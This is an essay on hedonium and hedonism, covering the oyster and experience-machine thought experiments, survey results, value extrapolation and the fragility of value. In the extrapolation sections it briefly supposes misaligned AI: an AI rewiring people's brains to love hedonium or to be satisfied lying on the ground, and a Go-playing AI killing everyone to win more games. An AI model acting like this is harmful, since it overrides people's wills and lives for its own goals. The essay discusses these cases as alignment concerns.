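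Describing hedonium as a Goodhart failure assumes that pleasure was a measure of something else, such as a good life. A hedonist thinks pleasure was the goal all along, and that friendship, health and success were measures of it. They were good measures as long as nobody could produce pleasure without them. To the hedonist, someone who insists on keeping them in a galaxy that could be full of hedonium is like a teacher who cares more about test scores than about what her pupils have learned.

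## Whether the common dislike of hedonium counts against it

Most people who hear about hedonium dislike the idea. When a theory of value implies something that nearly everyone finds repugnant, philosophers often count that as evidence against the theory. Hedonists reply that people would dislike hedonium even if it were the best thing there could be.

How much the dislike should count against hedonism depends on what causes it, and so on how likely it would be if hedonism were true. Suppose someone thinks hedonism is 50% likely to be true, and that people would be 95% likely to dislike hedonium if hedonism were false. If she thinks they would be 50% likely to dislike it if hedonism were true, their dislike should lower her confidence in hedonism to about 34%. But if she puts that chance at 90%, because evolution gave people so many other things to want, her confidence should fall only to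 about 49%.

### Oysters and composers

Philosophers tested reactions of this kind long before anyone wrote about hedonium. In a survey of the arguments about hedonism, Heathwood describes a passage from Plato's *Philebus* in which Socrates imagines a life of pleasure without any knowledge. A person living it could not remember past pleasures, look forward to new ones, or know that they were enjoying themselves. Socrates calls this the life of an oyster and concludes that a life with both pleasure and knowledge is better.

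The oyster example does not hold the amount of pleasure fixed, so it is a poor test of whether pleasure is enough without thought. Heathwood points out that remembering and looking forward are usually pleasant, so a hedonist can agree that the life with knowledge is better. Hedonium would have far more pleasure than either life. And if the oyster has no awareness of its present pleasure, it may not be feeling any, in which case the example has no bearing on hedonium.

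The early twentieth-century Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined an "oyster-like life" that goes on indefinitely, with very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain at each moment. If a human life contains 5 million hedons (500,000 waking hours at 10 hedons an hour) and the oyster gets a thousandth of a hedon an hour, the oyster overtakes the human after about 570,000 years. A pluralist might say that love and knowledge make the human life worth 200 times as much, but the oyster would still overtake it after about 114 million years. As Heathwood says, the case is a problem for everyone who thinks sensory pleasure has some value. McTaggart was not a hedonist, and he accepted that the oyster-like life would be better.

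His example tests whether enough of a very slight good can outweigh anything else. If the material with the most pleasure per joule feels only a faint contentment, a galaxy of hedonium raises the same question, with the pleasure spread across space instead of time, and anyone who rejects McTaggart's oyster has the same reason to reject the galaxy. If hedonium feels intense bliss, rejecting the oyster gives little reason to reject hedonium.

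In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) imagines that you are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers you a choice between two lives. One is that of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and will die at 77. The other is that of an oyster, whose only pleasure is mild, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but which can live as long as you like. Most people would choose Haydn, but a hedonist who simply adds up pleasure must prefer the oyster if its life is long enough.

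Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher who defends hedonism in the paper, thinks a hedonist can choose Haydn too. He imagines a woman who enjoys a glass of cold lemonade and then reads *Pride and Prejudice*. She might say that no amount of lemonade could make up for losing her enjoyment of the novel's wit and syntax. Crisp thinks she can say this and remain a hedonist, because she is still comparing enjoyments. But the derivation of hedonium requires treating pleasures as quantities of one thing that can be added together, and she no longer does that. A builder who agreed with her would put no resources into the pleasure of lemonade and would look for the most efficient way to produce the enjoyment of Jane Austen.

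Crisp then changes the example so that the angel also alters your desires. As an oyster, you would want the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than you now want anything. Like Heathwood, Crisp explains enjoyment by what the subject wants, and he thinks an experience is more enjoyable the more strongly the subject wants it. He says the hedonist must therefore accept that this oyster would have an excellent life. This oyster resembles hedonium more than the earlier ones do. Crisp suggests that we recoil from it partly because we judge it by our present preference for a life like Haydn's.

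The soul's choice still differs from a choice about hedonium, because the soul is choosing a life for itself and so asks which life would be better for whoever lives it. If hedonium contains no one who has a life, that question doesn't apply, and we can only ask whether a universe with hedonium in it is better.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in because we care about more than our experiences. He thought we also want to do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't make. New Statesman (2025) quotes his remark that plugging in is "a kind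 of suicide".

The experience machine is a better test than the oysters, because it keeps the felt quality of a rich human life and removes what usually produces it. But anyone who plugs in also gives up the life they already have, abandons people who may need them, and comes to believe many falsehoods. Making hedonium from bare rock involves none of this, since no one has to give up a life to make it and it has no beliefs that could be false.

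In another respect, hedonium is further from what people want than the machine is. Someone in the machine at least seems to have friends and a novel to finish. You could plug in for those experiences and still see no point in a process that felt only bliss.

Crisp discusses a version without the choice. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, and is kind, witty and loving. Q has been in an experience machine since birth and has exactly the same experiences as P. Hedonism implies that their lives are equally good for them, and Crisp admits that most of us will recoil from this.

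Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, argues that comparisons like this have a flaw he calls the Freebie Problem. P's life has as much pleasure as Q's, so choosing it means gaining contact with reality without giving up any pleasure. Even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose P's life, just in case reality matters too. Preferring P is therefore weak evidence against hedonism. The comparison with hedonium doesn't have this flaw, because anyone who would rather have one planet of people like P than a planet of hedonium is giving up an enormous amount of pleasure.

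Shelly Kagan describes a related case in which a businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his company is thriving. In fact his wife has been unfaithful, his children despise him, and his partner has embezzled the company's money. Heathwood suggests that the case may seem wrong because the man's aims have failed, which might be a defect in his life without making it worse for him. Hedonium need not have any aims, so it would lack this defect too.

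An example from Carlsmith shows how easily a reaction to the experience machine can be a reaction to the lack of consent. Phoebe, a physicist who loves her family, has signed a public declaration that nobody may put her in an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her, puts her in one anyway, and leaves behind an android that her family can't tell from her. Phoebe now has more pleasure than before. Carlsmith says he reacts directly to the fact that she said no, without first asking whether her life or the world is worse. People may recoil from hedonium for the same reason when they imagine a superintelligence dismantling the Earth to make it. That reason counts against converting an inhabited planet but doesn't apply to a lifeless one.

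### What the surveys found

Nozick didn't ask anyone whether they would plug in, but later researchers did. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 (84%) preferred reality. In a later study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), the figure was 71%, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. More people in that study accepted a pill with similar effects than accepted the machine, so some of the reluctance seems to be about tanks and electrodes.

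Felipe De Brigard (2010) had already reversed the question. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had lived their lives so far in an experience machine, and to say whether they would leave it. He told a third of them nothing about their real lives, a third that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really rich artists in Monaco. Only 3 of the 24 students in the prison group wanted to leave, while each of the other groups divided roughly evenly.

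De Brigard explains these results by status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. The status quo is reality in Nozick's version and the machine in De Brigard's. When he also told students that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% preferred the machine. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that people may also refuse Nozick's machine because they dislike risk.

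We learn little from the prisoners, since someone can value reality a good deal and still not want to go to prison for it. The other two groups are more informative but small. An even split among 24 people is compatible with anything from about 30% to 70% in the population the students came from. And if about half of them really would give up everyone they know to live in reality, it is hard to believe that they care only about how life feels.

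Not wanting to give up everyone you know might also be a good reason to stay in the machine. Basil Smith (2011) objected that De Brigard's scenarios treat relationships differently from Nozick's, so an apparent bias may be loyalty to friends and family. He also criticised the small samples and the lack of detail on procedure. When he ran a similar scenario with a more varied group from two countries, 71% preferred to stay in the machine. In a later survey, *Experience machine experiments*, Weijers found that relationships matter a lot to people's choices.

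To reduce the bias, Weijers also asked students to advise a stranger called Boris. In a 2011 survey, 45 of 93 students (48%) thought Boris should accept a permanent place in a machine. In another version, Boris had already spent his life switching between a machine and reality, so neither was the status quo. In that version, 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine for him. The difference is of borderline statistical significance. Weijers concludes that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to well-being.

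Some philosophers reply that they are trained to set such biases aside, so their verdicts on the machine should count for more. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, reports evidence against this. Some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it, and expertise does not appear to protect anyone from this kind of inconsistency. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, writes that hedonists take the results to show that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism.

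That claim may be right about the machine, but it doesn't extend to hedonium. Everyone in these surveys was choosing between two human lives, both of which included other people or what seemed to be other people. If every student had chosen the machine, that would show that they didn't mind whether their friends were simulated, but not that they would give up the experience of friendship for a stronger and simpler pleasure.

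Status quo bias can't explain all of the dislike either. It might explain why people don't want hedonium to replace the Earth, but few people are attached to the present state of a dead galaxy. Researchers could test this with a survey adapted from De Brigard's method. Respondents would imagine that astronomers had discovered that most of the universe was already hedonium, and that engineers had offered to dismantle some of it to make room for happy and varied human lives. Someone who opposed both making hedonium and dismantling it might be biased towards whatever exists, or might think that we owe more to existing minds than to possible ones. Someone who would gladly dismantle it dislikes hedonium for a reason other than status quo bias. Nobody appears to have run this survey.

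### Reasons to distrust the dislike

Nobody who dislikes hedonium has felt it. Carlsmith is not a hedonist, but he thinks it foolish to scorn pleasure of this kind. He writes that if you could experience it, it would seem like something of "sublimity and energy and boundlessness", with life, laughter and love in it, rather than like "a twitching lab rat on a heroin drip". He accuses people of picturing a cold and sterile pleasure and then rejecting their own picture.

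Words such as "homogeneous" and "tile" describe hedonium from the outside and leave out what it feels, just as describing a brain as damp grey tissue leaves out that the person is in love. People who say they would be bored as hedonium are mistaken, because boredom is unpleasant and hedonium contains nothing unpleasant. When they imagine an eternity of the same moment, they imagine someone who remembers the earlier moments and gets tired of them.

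But a person can correct these mistakes and still object. The nurse from the earlier example might accept that hedonium would feel better than the best hour of her life, and that she cannot imagine how much better. Her objection was that nobody in it has a daughter. A blissful process would know nothing about what was missing, so its bliss would not answer her objection. Carlsmith's defence shows that people underestimate how good hedonium would feel, but it doesn't show that feeling good is all that matters, and he does not claim that it does.

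The essay that pictured hedonium as a universe of devices simulating an enlightened monk makes a bolder argument. Its author claims that hedonium is what you already want, not that it is objectively best. The author thinks you fail to see this because of "value conflation", or mistaking something that usually goes with value for value itself.

The essay gives the example of Jack, who can take one of two piles of banknotes. The larger pile consists of $1 bills and the smaller of $100 bills, but he is too far away to read the numbers. He picks the larger pile, although the smaller is worth more. If Jack had grown up in a country with only $1 bills, he might struggle even to understand that a smaller pile could be worth more. The author thinks people who prefer human lives to hedonium are in the same position, because they have only encountered happiness in humans with varied lives and so have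 come to care about humanity and variety for their own sake.

The author separates variety from happiness by comparing ten seconds on a beach with five seconds on the beach followed by five at a waterfall, where every moment is equally enjoyable. If the second seems better, that may be only because we imagine a small thrill when the scene changes, which we already counted when we called the moments equally enjoyable. If you forgot everything each second, so that nothing could feel fresh, the two would seem equally good. The author then compares an ordinary, fairly happy American life with an equally long life spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss, and argues that we should prefer the wall once we stop counting variety twice.

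The warning against double counting is sound, and Heathwood mentions a similar argument from other hedonists. If we enjoy great art every time we see it, we may come to think that seeing it is good in itself. But ten seconds at a waterfall is a weak test of whether variety matters over a lifetime or across a galaxy, because few people who value variety think that each extra change of scene is worth something.

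Jack's case also differs from the choice about hedonium because he can read the numbers on the bills and confirm in a shop what they are worth. We have no similar way to check that pleasure corresponds to the currency and friendship only to the size of the pile. A pluralist can use the same story against the author, since someone who has only ever found pleasure in lives that were going well might mistake pleasure for what made those lives good.

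The author half expects some readers to remain unconvinced, and suggests that they may be making other conflations that nobody has identified yet. This makes it very hard to test the claim that hedonium is what you want. If you still don't want it, that should at some point count as evidence against the claim.

### From experience to the sum of valence

The same essay argues for hedonium without relying on examples. Its first premise is that if you prefer one situation to another, some difference between them must explain your preference. Its second is that a complete account of the conscious experiences in a situation is a complete account of the situation. These premises are supposed to imply that only the separate experiences matter, and that we can find a situation's value by adding up their valence.

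Both premises are open to question, but suppose they are true. If *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub> and so on are all the experiences in a world, they imply only that the world's value depends on the whole collection:

value = *f*(*e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub>, …, *e*<sub>n</sub>)

The conclusion needs something much more specific:

value = valence of *e*<sub>1</sub> + valence of *e*<sub>2</sub> + … + valence of *e*<sub>n</sub>

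To get from the first to the second, the author mistakenly argues that if experiences affected one another's value, some further fact would have to exist outside the experiences. A melody is only its notes and their order, yet nobody can find out how good it is by rating each note and adding up the ratings. Similarly, a complete list of experiences settles how varied they are, so the saturation view, on which copies of an experience add less and less value, needs no information beyond the list.

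Even if values did add up, how much each experience contributes might depend on more than its valence. Someone could think that understanding a proof is worth more than lying in the sun, even when the two feel equally good.

The premise about experience is also compatible with more views than the author seems to notice. Phoebe's real family are conscious and the simulated people in her machine are not, so a complete list of the world's experiences would show whether somebody loves her back. A person could accept that only experiences matter and still think Phoebe's are worth more when they match the feelings of real people around her.

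The remaining definition of valence is how much a person would prefer to live a moment again. If you are choosing only which moments to relive, it is almost true by definition that you should choose a life of maximum valence. But people also have preferences about things they could never relive, such as what happens to their children after they die.

### Whether pleasure shows us its own value

Hedonists can also try to explain the dislike by evolution. Crisp suggests that early hunter-gatherers who achieved more would have gained food and respect. We would then have come to prize achievement whether or not it has any value of its own. He thinks pleasure depends less on other people's opinions. His reason is that all human beings have sought pleasure, while some cultures seem to have cared little for individual achievement.

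But evolution explains our love of pleasure at least as well, and that explanation would hold whether or not pleasure was good. If an evolutionary origin discredits a value, it discredits pleasure as well as achievement. To avoid this, the hedonist needs a way of knowing that pleasure is good which doesn't work for other values.

In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that we know pleasure is good by direct acquaintance, which means by experiencing it ourselves, as we know what red looks like. She imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can't describe except by calling one good and the other bad. She thinks each of these qualities is both a fact about how an experience feels and a fact about value.

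She goes further and says that this is where the idea of intrinsic goodness comes from. A creature that had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant might still pursue things, but it would not know what it means for something to be worth pursuing. Rawlette therefore holds that being pleasant and being intrinsically good are the same thing by definition.

G. E. Moore objected that definitions of this kind leave an open question. We can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, but not whether pleasure is pleasant, so "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. On her view, the pleasure a torturer takes in his work is intrinsically good, but his liking for torture is so harmful that the whole situation is terrible. She thinks people have something like this in mind when they say that some pleasures are not good. But if someone sincerely said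 that pleasant feelings were intrinsically bad in every way, we would suspect that they were using "pleasant" for some other feeling.

Rawlette also cites evidence that the badness of pain is something felt. After a lobotomy, or on morphine, some patients still feel the sensation of an injury but no longer find it unpleasant. The surgeon Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who couldn't feel pain in their hands and feet. The sensors warned them when they were about to injure themselves, but they ignored the warnings. When the warning was real pain in another part of the body, they switched the system off. Rawlette concludes that pain has a felt quality that motivates us, and that no neutral signal can replace it. This would help someone building hedonium, since it suggests that a feeling such as unpleasantness can be separated from the rest of an experience.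 But the evidence shows only that pain motivates people, and a quality can do that without being the source of all value.

Carlsmith's reply depends on what goodness is. Some philosophers think it is something beyond all the facts about how the world is. If so, he argues, experiencing pleasure teaches you only how it feels. If this extra goodness belonged to eating bricks rather than to pleasure, a hot bath would feel the same and you would be just as convinced that it was good. You could claim a special faculty for detecting the extra property, but someone who is sure that Allan wronged Phoebe could claim the same faculty.

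Others, including Rawlette as Carlsmith reads her, think goodness is an ordinary feature of the world. They then have to show which feature the word "good" refers to. Rawlette says it refers to the way pleasure feels. If she is right, we are acquainted with goodness every time we enjoy something, but we don't learn from the enjoyment whether her definition is correct, which is what a doubter wants to know. Carlsmith imagines a witness to Phoebe's kidnapping who is equally sure that his hot bath is good and that the kidnapping is wrong. The hedonist tells him to keep the first belief and drop the second because of a long philosophical argument about the meaning of a word, rather than anything he notices in the bath.

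This doesn't refute hedonism. Carlsmith grants that we are unusually sure that pleasure is good, and even surer that pain is bad. But he argues that hedonists have no private source of moral knowledge, so they have to weigh their convictions against other people's, like anyone else. That seems right, and it means they have to weigh the common dislike of hedonium too.

### Very good and the only good

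Heathwood separates hedonism into two claims, that every pleasure is good in itself and that nothing else is. Moore attacked the first with the example of a drunkard who takes intense pleasure in breaking crockery, and others cite the pleasure murderers take in their victims' pain. These examples hardly matter for hedonium, which need not enjoy anything cruel or stupid. Its supposed superiority to every other future depends on the second claim.

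However good hedonium feels, other things could also be worth having, so the goodness of pleasure cannot establish that pleasure is the only good. Under Rawlette's test, it may be incoherent to say that pleasant feelings are bad in every way, but people can coherently say that knowledge is intrinsically good, and many do. Carlsmith's praise of optimal pleasure also leaves room for other goods.

The usual way to argue for the second claim is to imagine a life without pleasure and see what good is left in it. Crisp describes R, who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and behaves admirably, but takes no pleasure in any of this. If achievement and virtue were good for people in themselves, it seems R should be doing quite well, but it is hard to see how her life is good for her.

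But R's case supports only the claim that a good life needs some enjoyment. Suppose the value of a life were its enjoyment multiplied by everything else worth having. A life like R's, with 0 for enjoyment and 10 for the rest, would score 0. So would hedonium, with 1,000 for enjoyment and 0 for the rest, while a modest life with 5 for each would score 25. Crisp asks why, if appreciating a novel can add value alongside enjoyment, it can't add value alone. One possible answer is that, as in this multiplication, each factor makes a difference only when the other is present. This may not be the right account of a good life, but R's case doesn't rule it out.

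What is good for someone also differs from what makes the world better, and Crisp says he is defending hedonism only as a theory of what is good for someone. Heathwood thinks the removal test gives some support to that theory, because a benefit ought to appeal in some way to the person who receives it. He finds no similar support for hedonism about the world, because nothing can appeal to a universe. He cites W. D. Ross, who compared two universes with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Ross thought almost everyone would call the first universe better, but a hedonist about the world has to call them equal. The argument for hedonium needs hedonism about the world, which has less support than hedonism about what is good for someone.

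How much the dislike of hedonium counts against it therefore depends on what people compare it with. If someone disliked a galaxy of hedonium even when the alternative was bare rock, it would be reasonable to suspect a failure of imagination.

The most obvious explanation for the dislike is that people are picturing something dull or cold, and Carlsmith's description may change their minds. But someone may prefer hedonium to rock and still prefer a galaxy of happy, varied people to either. She already agrees that pleasure is good, and her preference isn't status quo bias, because neither galaxy exists. To change her mind, a hedonist would have to show that everything else she values about those people is only a sign of their pleasure. Neither Jack's piles of money nor acquaintance with a hot bath shows that.

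## Whether extrapolating human values could arrive at hedonium

Someone who says she prefers a galaxy of varied people to a galaxy of hedonium is reporting her current values, which could change. A hedonist can reply that she would prefer hedonium if she knew more and thought for longer. This prediction could be false even if hedonism is true. Whether it is true depends on what counts as thinking further, and it holds for everyone only if different people would reach the same conclusion.

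### Extrapolation as a procedure

*Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, Arbital's online reference entry on a theory of Yudkowsky's, illustrates extrapolation with a simple request. A friend asks you to fetch the orange juice from the fridge. There isn't any, but there is lemonade, so you bring that because you think he would want it if he could see inside the fridge. You added a fact he lacked to your model of how he decides, then worked out what he would choose. Yudkowsky thinks that when we ask what is right, we are asking for the result of a much longer extrapolation of the same kind, carried out on ourselves.

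The procedure has four parts:

1. It starts from the values a person has now.
2. It adds knowledge, time to consider more arguments, and self-knowledge.
3. It needs rules for deciding which changes of mind count and what to do when values conflict.
4. Its output is what the person would then value.

Arbital starts from everything we now care about, including the goods listed by the philosopher William Frankena, such as life, consciousness, health, pleasure and happiness. It argues that however confused we may be about morality, we can be fairly sure that the correct list does not consist only of paperclips. That argument has less force against hedonium because pleasure is already on the list, so only the other goods would have to be removed.

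Self-knowledge can lead people to stop wanting some things. One of Arbital's examples is somebody who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

The rules in the third part are the hardest to write. Some things change minds without giving anyone a reason. Arbital mentions patterns of rotating spirals that might hack a human brain, and Yudkowsky wants to exclude these. He also wants the output to depend on the mind you have now. A pill that would make you want to murder people doesn't make murder right. An AI that rewired everyone to love hedonium would therefore not have shown that human values lead to hedonium. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes a similar shortcut, in which a machine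 built to satisfy as many human desires as possible alters people's brains until they are perfectly satisfied lying on the ground.

It is less clear whether feeling hedonium's bliss would count as learning something. Suppose the nurse from the earlier example spends an hour in a state just as pleasant, then gets up convinced that nothing else matters. She may have learned a fact about pleasure that she could not have learned any other way, or the hour may have acted on her like a drug. We can't tell which from her conviction, because she would be equally convinced either way. One test is to pair the same bliss with something arbitrary, such as the sight of a paperclip. If she came back devoted to paperclips, we should suspect that intense reward attaches people to whatever comes with it. A hedonist could still say that in the first case she had become attached to the right thing.

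The procedure's designer has to decide whether to include that hour, and the decision might determine the output. Including it makes hedonium a much more likely result, but leaving it out may mean ignoring the most relevant experience there is.

"Extrapolation" can also mean extending values to situations they do not yet cover. Before reliable contraception, most people had little reason to ask whether they wanted sex, children, or the two together. Once contraception separated the two, they had to decide, and their earlier behaviour was consistent with several answers. Engineered pleasure would similarly separate pleasure from the lives that now contain it, and people would have to decide whether they valued the pleasure, the lives, or the two together.

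Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, calls the general difficulty the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). A person's actions reveal her attitude to only some of the outcomes she cares about, and an AI meant to serve her has to predict her attitude to the rest. He points out that this would be relatively easy if she valued things strictly in proportion to pleasure and pain.

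### If hedonism is simply true

A hedonist may not care what anyone's extrapolated values are. If it is a fact that only pleasure is good and that more of it is always better, a universe of hedonium is the best outcome, whatever people would want after reflection. Bostrom considers this possibility in *Superintelligence*, and Häggström asks what else would have to be true before an AI acted on it.

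Häggström finds three conditions: there must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and any such agent that learns it must act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. If the third condition fails, an AI whose only goal is to win at Go could know that killing everyone would reduce total pleasure, and do it anyway to win more games.

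If hedonistic utilitarianism and the Tall Order are both true, building a superintelligent AI would doom us. If only hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the AI's designers might be able to give it whatever values they liked. They would then have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

The third condition may fail for people too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that a true morality would probably strike most people as very strange. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they may avoid learning an unwelcome truth, as some people avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity. If belief doesn't automatically motivate them, they may accept the truth and ignore it, as the nurse could if she came to believe that hedonium is the best possible thing but still spent Saturday working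 on her shed.

Like this view, Yudkowsky's theory allows people to be wrong about what is right. Arbital compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. There can be six apples even if everyone miscounts, and a pill that makes you see seven doesn't add one. But the result of an extrapolation depends on the mind it starts from. A paperclip maximiser makes no mistake in reasoning when it ignores what we would conclude. If one person's extrapolation ended in hedonium, that alone would not show where another person's would end.

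The two routes also differ in what can correct an error. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" against false predictions. Someone who expects a bridge to hold will find out if it doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks nothing comparable happens with ultimate goals, and that agents could reflect on their goals and stably hold many different sets of them. If he is right, two people could extrapolate their values, correct every factual error and still disagree about hedonium.

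### A route that ends in hedonium

Suppose the nurse has all the time she wants, and a hedonist to talk to. He leads her through four steps:

1. Pleasure is good in itself.
2. It makes no difference what species feels it, or whether the mind is living tissue or software.
3. More of it is always better.
4. The other things she values are good only because of the pleasure they bring.

If she accepts all four, she needs only the engineering argument about efficiency to conclude that hedonium is the best use of a spare galaxy.

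The first step is easy for her. On the second, she already thinks it matters whether her dog is happy, and can find no reason to care less about an equally happy animal on another planet, or a program that feels the same. But she might accept that species is irrelevant without accepting that individuals are interchangeable. She can give a stranger's happiness the same weight as her neighbour's and still see no reason to create more strangers. She might also go on caring most about her own children. Carlsmith points out that many human values are selfish or partial in this way, and that the assumption that reflection removes this partiality is convenient but not obviously true.

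The third step commits the nurse to more than it seems to. Forethought considers what would have happened if the fertility rate in the United States had never fallen below four children per woman. The country would now have more than a billion people, and a total utilitarian could see the smaller families of the past century and a half as an enormous loss of well-being. Few people see them that way, even if they are glad that their own children exist. The nurse could stop here by saying that more pleasure is better only for those who are alive, or that extra pleasure adds less and less value.

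If she accepts only the first three steps, she will welcome some hedonium but still value friendship and knowledge for themselves. She will give them up only if she also accepts the fourth step.

De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage from David Hume that seems to support the hedonist. In it, a man exercises because he wants to be healthy, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. If all her chains of reasons ended in pleasure or pain, the fourth step would be true of her values.

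De Font-Reaulx agrees that people value a great many things for the sake of others, and gives a formula for how this works. In simplified form, the value of an outcome *o* is

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + (the difference *o* makes to other things she values)

where r(*o*) is the value that *o* has in itself. Suppose the nurse is deciding whether to invite a friend round. Leave aside how much the friend would enjoy it. A pleasant evening is worth 10 to the nurse and a dull one 0. With the friend there, the evening has a 90% chance of being pleasant, and alone it has a 30% chance. The visit therefore raises the expected value of her evening from 3 to 9, a difference of 6. If she values the visit at 10 altogether, the remaining 4 is r, the value of seeing her friend apart from how pleasant the evening is.

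The hedonist says r should be 0. Her behaviour doesn't show who is right, because she would invite the friend in either case. But suppose a pill gives her a 90% chance of a pleasant evening alone. The friend now makes no difference to how pleasant the evening is likely to be, so if r is 0, she should no longer care whether the friend comes. If she still cares, one of her chains of reasons ends with her friend.

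De Font-Reaulx remarks in passing that pleasure and pain have turned out to be implausible as the basic quantity from which people derive their other values. So the nurse's reasons can form long chains that don't all end in pleasure.

The hedonist can still try to persuade the nurse that the 4 is a mistake. He might say that she cares about friends for themselves only because evolution favoured people who did. This would change her mind only if she objected to that origin, and she may be perfectly happy with it. In the green shoes example, learning where his view came from changed the man's mind because he didn't want to be acting out of bitterness.

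He could also appeal to simplicity. One basic value is simpler than ten, and scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. According to Forethought, an extrapolation procedure leaves open how much weight to give simplicity compared with a person's initial intuitions. If the nurse gives simplicity enough weight, she will dismiss the 4 as noise and arrive at hedonium.

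### A route that keeps other goods

Suppose the nurse has a twin sister with the same values, who learns the same facts and hears the same arguments but gives simplicity less weight. She accepts the first three steps. At the fourth, she imagines taking the pill, notices that she would still want her friend to come, and concludes that pleasure can't be all she values.

Then she applies the hedonist's other arguments to friendship and knowledge. If it doesn't matter which species feels a pleasure, perhaps it doesn't matter which species loves or understands something. If more pleasure is better, more understanding may be better too. She also notices that these goods depend on one another. She wouldn't want to know everything and enjoy nothing, and a friendship is worth more to her if both people enjoy it.

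On reflection, she drops a grudge, some local pride based on a false story, and her belief that a good life has to be a human one. The future she would choose might contain no human beings and be much happier than any human society, but its inhabitants would still know things and care about one another.

Neither sister has made a factual error or contradicted herself. They disagree because the procedure does not specify how much weight to give simplicity. Asking how much weight each would give it after further reflection would not settle the disagreement, because that reflection needs a rule too, and each sister could again choose the one that suits her. At some point somebody has to choose a rule that the procedure does not provide.

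### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky thinks it would be a disaster if the future took the wrong route. Carlsmith quotes his claim that a future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". On this view, human value has several dimensions, and losing just one of them can be enough to make the future worthless. Carlsmith gives three of his examples:

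- Without boredom, a civilisation might replay one perfect experience for ever.
- If nobody cared about contact with reality, everyone might end up in experience machines.
- If nobody cared about consciousness, the future might be full of apparently flourishing beings that feel nothing.

Hedonium, as people usually picture it, is the first example almost exactly. It also lacks contact with reality, although it is conscious.

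Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objects that these are very particular ways for values to differ slightly, since each removes a whole concern. They don't show what would happen if a civilisation cared about reality 10% less than we do. Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim. He imagines an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, and says that if you begin to mutate it, the value of what an AI makes from it falls off rapidly. But a small change to a description can be a large change to the values it describes, just as deleting the word "not" from a contract may reverse its meaning.

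An example shows where each of them is right. Suppose a civilisation divides 100 units of resources between pleasure, *x*, and all other goods, *y*. The value of the result might be √(*xy*) if each is worth little without the other, or the average of *x* and *y* if each is worth just as much alone.

| Pleasure *x* | Other goods *y* | √(*xy*) | Average of *x* and *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (hedonium) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
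| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 49 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

On the square-root formula, an even split scores 50 and hedonium scores 0, so leaving out everything but pleasure loses all the value, as Yudkowsky would expect. But a slightly uneven split of 60 and 40 loses only 2%, which supports Grace. Starting from hedonium, moving one unit from pleasure to other goods raises the score to about a fifth of the best possible. On the average formula, every split scores 50, so hedonium is neither better nor worse than any other split.

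The two formulas also give different results when pleasure takes fewer resources to produce. Suppose engineers find a design that yields 1,000 units of pleasure per unit of resources, while each unit of other goods still takes one unit of resources. On the average formula, hedonium now scores 50,000 and an even split about 25,000. On the square-root formula, hedonium still scores 0, and an even split is still best, with a score of about 1,580. The usual argument for hedonium is that it produces pleasure so efficiently. For someone with square-root values, that efficiency makes the half already devoted to pleasure more valuable but gives no reason to increase it.

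The square-root formula is too harsh in one respect, because it makes a galaxy of bliss worth no more than bare rock. Anyone who thinks pleasure is good in itself could add, say, a tenth of *x* to the score. In the original example, hedonium would then be worth 10 and an even split would be worth 55.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* scores a future by multiplying factors together, which works like the square-root formula. In a toy model with five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average factor is ½, but the average product is ½<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score less than 0.034, while the best one in a thousand score 0.48 or more. A future with 0.9 on every factor scores 0.59. One with a perfect score on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth scores only 0.1, even though its factors average 0.82.

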